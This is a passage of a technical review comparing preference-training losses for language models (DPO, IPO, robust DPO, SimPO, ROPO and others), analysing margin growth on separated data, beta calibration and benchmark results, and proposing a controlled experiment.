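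Chen, He and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum also depends on how responses are sampled, unless the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. When they do, DPO has an advantage over IPO, because the size of IPO's margins still depends on which responses the data contain, even though IPO gets their order right.

Sampling matters more when developers train in rounds on the policy's own responses. IPO limits the margin relative to the current reference policy. If everyone prefers A to B and developers replace the reference with the latest policy after each round, each round adds 5 to the log-odds of A over B at beta = 0.1. Ten rounds add 50, so the finite target slows the divergence but does not prevent it.

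Cyclic preferences can prevent the policy from settling when the reference is fixed. Suppose three responses beat one another in a cycle by equal majorities. Chen, He and colleagues' condition implies that fully on-policy training at beta = 0.1 then oscillates once the majorities exceed 67%. Mixing in responses from a fixed source or raising beta can restore stability. Chen, He and colleagues find the same kinds of behaviour in DPO.

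The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that an online version of IPO, which uses on-policy sampling, is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that seeks a policy no other policy beats on average. That goal is reasonable when preferences are cyclic and no single response is best.

### Absolute probabilities

Likelihood displacement can still happen under IPO. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same number changes neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss.

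In the earlier pair, the reference log-probabilities are −40 for the preferred response and −38 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −50 and −53, then $h = 5$ and the IPO loss is zero, although the preferred response has become 22,000 times less likely. IPO's target removes the incentive to widen the gap once $h$ reaches 5, but it does not restore the probability that both responses have lost.

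Azar and colleagues' uniqueness theorem shows that, in principle, the ratios determine all the probabilities if comparisons cover every possible response to a prompt, because the probabilities must sum to one. Two responses per prompt fall far short of that coverage.

Jiang and colleagues instead add a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference model's training data. This term acts on absolute probabilities. They also replace the squared error with $-\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)\big)$, which is bounded but keeps falling as the margin between the two log-probabilities grows. On a one-sided pair, therefore, only the added term can give the margin a finite optimum.

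## What do language-model experiments show about these remedies?

When researchers tune DPO and IPO separately, the two usually produce models of about the same quality. Losses that clearly outperform others often let the margin grow further, and some of them have no finite optimum on a one-sided pair. But none of these experiments were designed to vary separation, and most stop after a few passes through the data.

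### Flipped labels on film reviews

Chowdhury and colleagues compared five losses on a task where the correct preference labels were known. A GPT-2 Large model, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, generated four continuations from the first 20 tokens of each review. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the more positive one in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, about 1.6 passes over the 10,000 training pairs.

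The flips turn a 100% preference into a 60% one. If a model learns only the average label and cannot memorize individual labels, we can calculate the optimal $h$ for each loss. For the table, we assume beta = 0.1 for every loss and epsilon = 0.4 for the two that need it. The paper lists that beta for the three versions of DPO but gives none for IPO or SLiC.

| Loss | Optimal $h$ for a 60% preference | Mean reward after 200 steps | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
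|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | infinite | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The rewards follow the targets almost exactly, so the experiment may mainly have measured how far each loss moves the policy. At beta = 0.01, IPO's target would have been 10, the same as SLiC's in this experiment. Without a search over beta for each loss, the ranking doesn't show that squared or smoothed losses handle noise badly.

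The targets do not fully explain the results. DPO's mean reward dropped to 0.72 at step 400 before recovering to 0.88. The learning rate of 0.001 is high for preference training, so the run may have been unstable. The ranking of the methods also changed when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a reward model on the noisy labels and optimized against it with PPO. Smoothing then raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss reached 0.94. In that setup developers can rescale the rewards, so the small reward gaps that smoothing produces need not limit the policy.

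The control run, which had no flipped labels, is more directly relevant to separation. Its labels follow a single score and never contradict one another, so they are completely separated if each response has its own implicit reward. DPO still kept a mean reward of 0.99 through all 1,000 steps. This is weak evidence that separation is harmless, because the reward cannot exceed 1 and does not measure fluency or variety.

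Flipping labels also removes some of the separation. If all six pairs among four continuations stay in the data, flips at a rate of 40% create enough contradictions to meet Ford's condition for about 36% of prompts, compared with none without flips. The data in the noisy runs was therefore less separated than in the control run, and the noisy runs did worse.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this time without adding noise. They tried four values of epsilon for robust DPO, found that 0.1 worked best and used the same value for conservative DPO. Beta stayed at 0.1. The table shows how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the preferred responses in the data:

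| Model | Judge | Conservative DPO | DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 13B Chat | 18.3% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 39.2% | 45.8% | 51.2% |

The three methods rank in the same order as on the film reviews. Robust DPO is the only one with a tuned epsilon, which may explain part of its lead. However, in the experiments on annotator reliability described earlier, DPO with label smoothing slightly outperformed ordinary DPO on Mistral 7B.

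### Noise and separation have opposite effects on the margin

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive how random label flips affect DPO when there are enough labels to average them out. If the true preference is $p$ and a share $\eta$ of the labels are flipped, DPO fits $p + (1-2p)\,\eta$. With 40% of labels flipped, a true preference of 90% becomes 58%, and at beta = 0.1 the best $h$ falls from 22 to 3.2.

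Noise makes the margin too small when the model averages over many labels, and robust DPO enlarges it to compensate. If the model can fit each label separately, separation makes the margin too large, and smoothing and IPO limit its growth. A noise experiment may involve either problem.

ROPO uses a loss that gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. It also discards the pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of the discarded data with new responses from the model. Liang and colleagues used it to train Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison and Reddit summaries. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell by no more than 4%. They contrast this with an earlier finding that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points can reduce DPO's win rate by 30%.

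ROPO's filter makes separation more likely. Suppose eight of ten judges prefer the first response, and the model has learned this. The two dissenting labels then have the highest loss, so a filter that discards 20% of the data removes both, which moves the optimum from $h = 13.9$ to infinity. ROPO's resistance to noise therefore cannot come from a finite target. ROPO also combines three techniques, so its headline result does not show how much the loss contributes.

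### Does IPO also lose quality far from the reference?

Language-model experiments show problems when beta is too small or training runs too long. Tang and colleagues tested this with small T5 models that summarize text. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the training pairs and later judged the results, so the researchers knew the true preference. They trained with six losses, including those of DPO and IPO, and nine values of beta from 0.01 to 100. They ran each for 20,000 steps and evaluated the model every 2,000.

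For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences. A finite target therefore did not prevent the decline. At Tang and colleagues' beta of 0.01, IPO's target is $h = 100$, which may be well past the point where quality peaks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for DPO, IPO and SLiC. Quality often started to fall before the first pass through the data ended. During that pass, the model has seen each pair at most once, so repeated training on the same one-sided pairs cannot explain the early decline.

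In Tang and colleagues' runs, the losses differed mainly in which beta worked best. The squared loss and its truncated version peaked near beta = 1, and most of the others near 10. The quadratic approximation around the reference policy explains the direction of this difference. Under it, DPO with a given beta behaves like Tang and colleagues' IPO with half that beta, so DPO needs a larger beta for the same regularization. The approximation predicts a factor of two, but the observed gap is closer to ten. They tried only 1, 5 and 10 in that range, so the true ratio is uncertain.

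When beta was small, the KL divergence was about the same for every loss. This fits the account of slow growth, because a target has little effect if the run ends before any margin gets near it. At large beta, the squared losses kept the policy closer to the reference than the other losses did.

Tang and colleagues also examined how well the average of $h^2$ on the training pairs reflects the KL divergence. The two rose together when beta was large, but the relationship weakened when beta was small and $h^2$ grew quickly. They say that the KL divergence varied far more than $h^2$, but the ranges they give both span a factor of 100.

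In a second test, they trained on the original human labels and used PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with beta between 0.1 and 1. At beta = 0.1, IPO beat DPO in 51–52% of comparisons, a statistical tie at this sample size.

### What equal beta means for different losses

Many comparisons use the same beta, or the same short list of candidate betas, for every loss. This is unfair because beta's effect differs between losses in at least three ways.

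Near the reference policy, DPO at beta = 0.1 behaves like a squared loss with a target of $h = 20$. IPO has the same target at beta = 0.025 in Azar and colleagues' notation and at beta = 0.05 in Tang and colleagues'. At equal beta, IPO's target is therefore a quarter or half of DPO's initial target, depending on the notation.

**Step size.** Kruzhilov showed that lowering beta shrinks DPO's gradient. With the preprint's IPO loss, lowering beta increases the gradient instead. At beta = 0.01, the initial slopes in $h$ are 0.005 for DPO and 100 for IPO.

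Some software averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response instead of summing them. IPO's target of 5 at beta = 0.1 then applies per token, so for two responses of 200 tokens the total $h$ would have to reach 1,000. The widest margins that Kruzhilov measured under DPO were only about 1.4 per token, in responses of 500 tokens. IPO with averaging therefore puts almost no effective limit on $h$ at this beta. If a paper reports only "IPO, beta = 0.1", readers can't tell how large the limit was, because they don't know whether the log-probabilities were summed or averaged.

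Kruzhilov removes the effect on step size by dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta h}}{2}$$

This loss has the same minimizers as the original, but its slope at $h = 0$ is $-\tfrac12$ for every $\beta$, so $\beta$ controls only how quickly the slope approaches zero as $h$ grows. If training on a pair stops once the slope's magnitude falls below a fixed threshold, it stops at the same logit margin $u$ for every $\beta$, and $h$ at that point is proportional to $1/\beta$. With the original loss, $h$ at the stopping point first rises and then falls as $\beta$ increases.

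As the algebra predicts, the new loss reproduced ordinary DPO when Kruzhilov adjusted the learning rate to match. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, the two losses did not differ significantly on two benchmarks. The change makes comparisons easier to interpret but doesn't create a finite optimum, because the loss on a one-sided pair still falls toward $-(\log 2)/\beta$ as $h$ grows.

Because of these differences, the same beta can regularize different losses by different amounts. Researchers can search for the best beta and learning rate for each loss, or compare policies at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues did both to some extent by searching over beta, trying two learning rates and plotting quality against divergence. They found the smallest differences between losses.

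### DPO and IPO on chat benchmarks

In January 2024, Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad label for each response. The first runs used a faulty version of IPO that summed log-probabilities over tokens. Once Hugging Face averaged them instead, on the advice of IPO's inventors, IPO performed about as well as DPO. As just explained, averaging largely removes the limit on $h$ at common values of beta, so this result is little evidence about whether the limit helps.

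Later in 2024, Meng, Xia and Chen compared many losses in their paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, and tuned the settings of each method. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, reprint the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct and add their own method, which they applied on top of SimPO. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard compares it with an older GPT-4 on 500:

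| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| SLiC | 33.9% | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| Kim and colleagues' loss with SimPO | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

DPO leads IPO by 1.4 points on the length-controlled measure and trails by the same amount on Arena-Hard. The two differ clearly only on the raw win rate, which tends to favor longer answers. SLiC does much worse here, although the hinge loss tied with the others in Tang and colleagues' tests. The full SLiC method also includes a supervised term that those tests left out, so we can't tell from a method's name which loss was responsible for its results. These models are more than two years old.

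A newer comparison is less favourable to IPO. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, choosing beta from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for every method. A language model judged 1,000 held-out cases twice, with the summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. Rho reports wins minus losses for the margin-adaptive method, MADPO, which weights each pair using a reward model:

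| Opponent | MADPO's wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| IPO | 65 to 68 points |
| DPO | 31 to 35 points |
| Beta-DPO, which adjusts beta for each batch | 2 to 11 points |

The ranges cover different sampling temperatures. IPO and DPO were not compared directly, but IPO lost to the same opponent by about twice as much as DPO did, so it was probably worse. Rho concludes that a uniform target is too rigid. The search range may also have put IPO at a disadvantage. IPO's targets at the three betas are 50, 10 and 5, while DPO's initial targets are 200, 40 and 20. IPO would have needed a beta of 0.0025 to match DPO's initial target of 200. MADPO and beta-DPO also had extra settings to tune.

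### When sharper preferences do better

Rho also tested the two halves of MADPO separately. One half reduces the weight of clear-cut pairs, and the other "amplifies" close pairs. Ordinary DPO scored 42 to 45 points on wins minus losses against the untrained model. Reducing the weight of clear-cut pairs alone raised the score to 48 to 52, and amplifying close pairs alone raised it to 80 to 83.

The formula for the weights suggests that amplification, like ROPO's filter, nearly removes the labels that keep the margin small. Suppose the reward model scores the first response 1 point above the second, which implies that 73% of judges would prefer the first. With an amplification factor of 4, a label for the first response gets a weight of 1.34 and a label for the second gets 0.07. The weighted labels then favour the first response by 98% to 2%, which raises the best logit margin from 1 to 4.

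Of Rho's results, the gain from giving clear pairs less weight best fits the separation account, because those pairs have the widest margins, but it is by far the smaller of the two gains.

Kim and colleagues get wide margins in a different way. They treat preference training as ratio matching, fitting $R = e^{-u}$, the model's odds that the rejected response wins, to the odds in the data. Many losses can measure the mismatch, including DPO's. If every true preference lies strictly between 0 and 1, these losses all have the same optimum, so beta has the same meaning as a preference scale in each. Kim and colleagues also scale their preferred loss to match DPO's gradient at the start of training, which makes the comparison at equal beta fairer than most.

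On a one-sided pair, the observed odds for the rejected response are zero, and every loss in this family keeps lowering $R$ towards zero. The losses differ in how hard they push. For Kim and colleagues' loss, which has a parameter $\lambda$, the slope in $u$ has the size

$$\frac{e^{-(\lambda+1)u}+e^{\lambda u}}{4}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the slope levels off at one quarter, so a free margin grows in proportion to training, as it does in robust DPO. If $\lambda$ is positive, the slope eventually increases with the margin. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the slope is 0.5 when $u = 0$ and 3.0 when $u = 5$, where DPO's slope has fallen to 0.007. On separated data, this increasing slope produces a more extreme form of the problem that Azar and colleagues described.

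Yet it beat DPO. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and GPT-J on Reddit summaries, with the same beta, learning rate and batch size for every loss. GPT-4 judged the results against the preferred responses:

| Loss | Pythia, win rate | Pythia, entropy | GPT-J, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 | 47.0% |
| f-DPO with a chi-squared divergence | 53.5% | 2.37 | 46.0% |
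| Kim and colleagues' loss | 57.0% | 3.01 | 61.0% |

Raising $\lambda$ up to a point increased both the win rate and the entropy, which measures the variety of the model's output. The margins also spread out, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the wider margins contributed to the gain. If margins of this size were already collapsing the policy, we would expect the output to become less varied.

The win rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used about 200 prompts. If so, the 8.5-point difference on Pythia is less than two standard errors, but the 14-point difference on GPT-J is harder to attribute to chance.

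The evidence is mixed for a method that does limit a probability ratio. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) trains on single responses labelled good or bad. Its loss, RDRO, stops raising a good response's probability once it reaches $1/\alpha$ times the reference value. The paper sets $\alpha$ to the share of good responses in the data, which was 0.39 in one data set and 0.5 in the other, so the limits were 2.6 and 2. An earlier method, DDRO, fits a ratio that can diverge.

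With Llama 3 8B, RDRO won 17.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons on the first data set, compared with 15.7% for DDRO. On the second data set they did about the same, with 17.1% for RDRO and 17.3% for DDRO. The limit applies only to good responses. The loss lowers the probability of bad ones without end, so the gap between a good and a bad response still has no finite optimum. Takahashi and colleagues did not test DPO or IPO.

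### How well the evidence fits the separation account

The strongest support comes from long training runs. In the experiments by Pipano and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues described earlier, DPO's win rate kept falling with more passes through the data, as we would expect if training keeps widening margins that have no finite optimum.

However, Tang and colleagues also saw quality decline under the squared loss, so moving too far from the reference can do harm even when the optimum is finite. The decline could also come from a reward that stops matching real quality, likelihood displacement or a learning rate that is too high. None of these studies checked whether the training pairs were separated.

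Several results suggest that separation may not matter much in practice, at least in short runs. Robust DPO did better than conservative DPO, although only conservative DPO has a finite optimum on one-sided pairs. Kim and colleagues' loss did better than DPO even though it produced wider margins. IPO's finite target gave it no consistent advantage.

These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts little difference at this stage of training. Kruzhilov measured median logit margins of only about 0.5 to 1.4 at common values of beta. At a margin of $u = 1$, the slope of the DPO loss is −0.27, compared with −0.25 for its quadratic approximation. A typical pair therefore behaves much as it would under a squared loss with a target of $u = 2$. The DPO loss's lack of a finite optimum matters only for the few pairs with very wide margins.

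The studies also measure quality in different ways, so their gains are hard to compare. The judges range from a sentiment classifier to GPT-4, and the baselines include the starting model, the preferred responses in the data and GPT-4 Turbo. Few studies report how large the margins became, so we usually cannot tell whether training reached a finite target. Among those that do, Kruzhilov gives the distribution of the margins, Kim and colleagues plot their spread, and Tang and colleagues track the average of $h^2$.

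### A direct test

A direct test would vary separation while keeping the prompts and responses the same. Tang and colleagues' setup suggests an easy way to do this. A preference model can supply a probability for each pair, and researchers can draw as many labels from it as they need. One training set would contain pairs with ten unanimous labels, and another the same pairs with one dissenting label each. A third would keep a single label per pair, as most real data sets do.

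The losses should also start from the same finite margin. Smoothing with epsilon = 0.25 and Firth's correction both give $h = 11$ for a single label at beta = 0.1, and IPO does so at beta = 0.045. With free margins, the theory then predicts these optimal values of $h$:

| Labels for the pair | DPO | Smoothing | IPO | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 11 | 11 | 30 |
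| 9 of 10 | 22 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 18 |

If separation causes the damage, DPO trained on unanimous labels should keep getting worse, while DPO trained on labels with one dissent in ten should level off. If distance from the reference is the cause, the two DPO models should be equally good whenever their KL divergences are equal. Comparing one label per pair with ten would show whether a limit that grows with the evidence, as Firth's does, is better than a fixed one.

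Training would have to run much longer than usual. By the formula for a free margin, DPO needs about eight times as much training to reach $h = 44$ as to reach 22. Throughout training, the researchers would need to record $h$ for every training pair, the probability of the preferred response, and the KL divergence. They should also evaluate the models with a judge that did not supply the labels, since a policy can learn the labeling judge's quirks.
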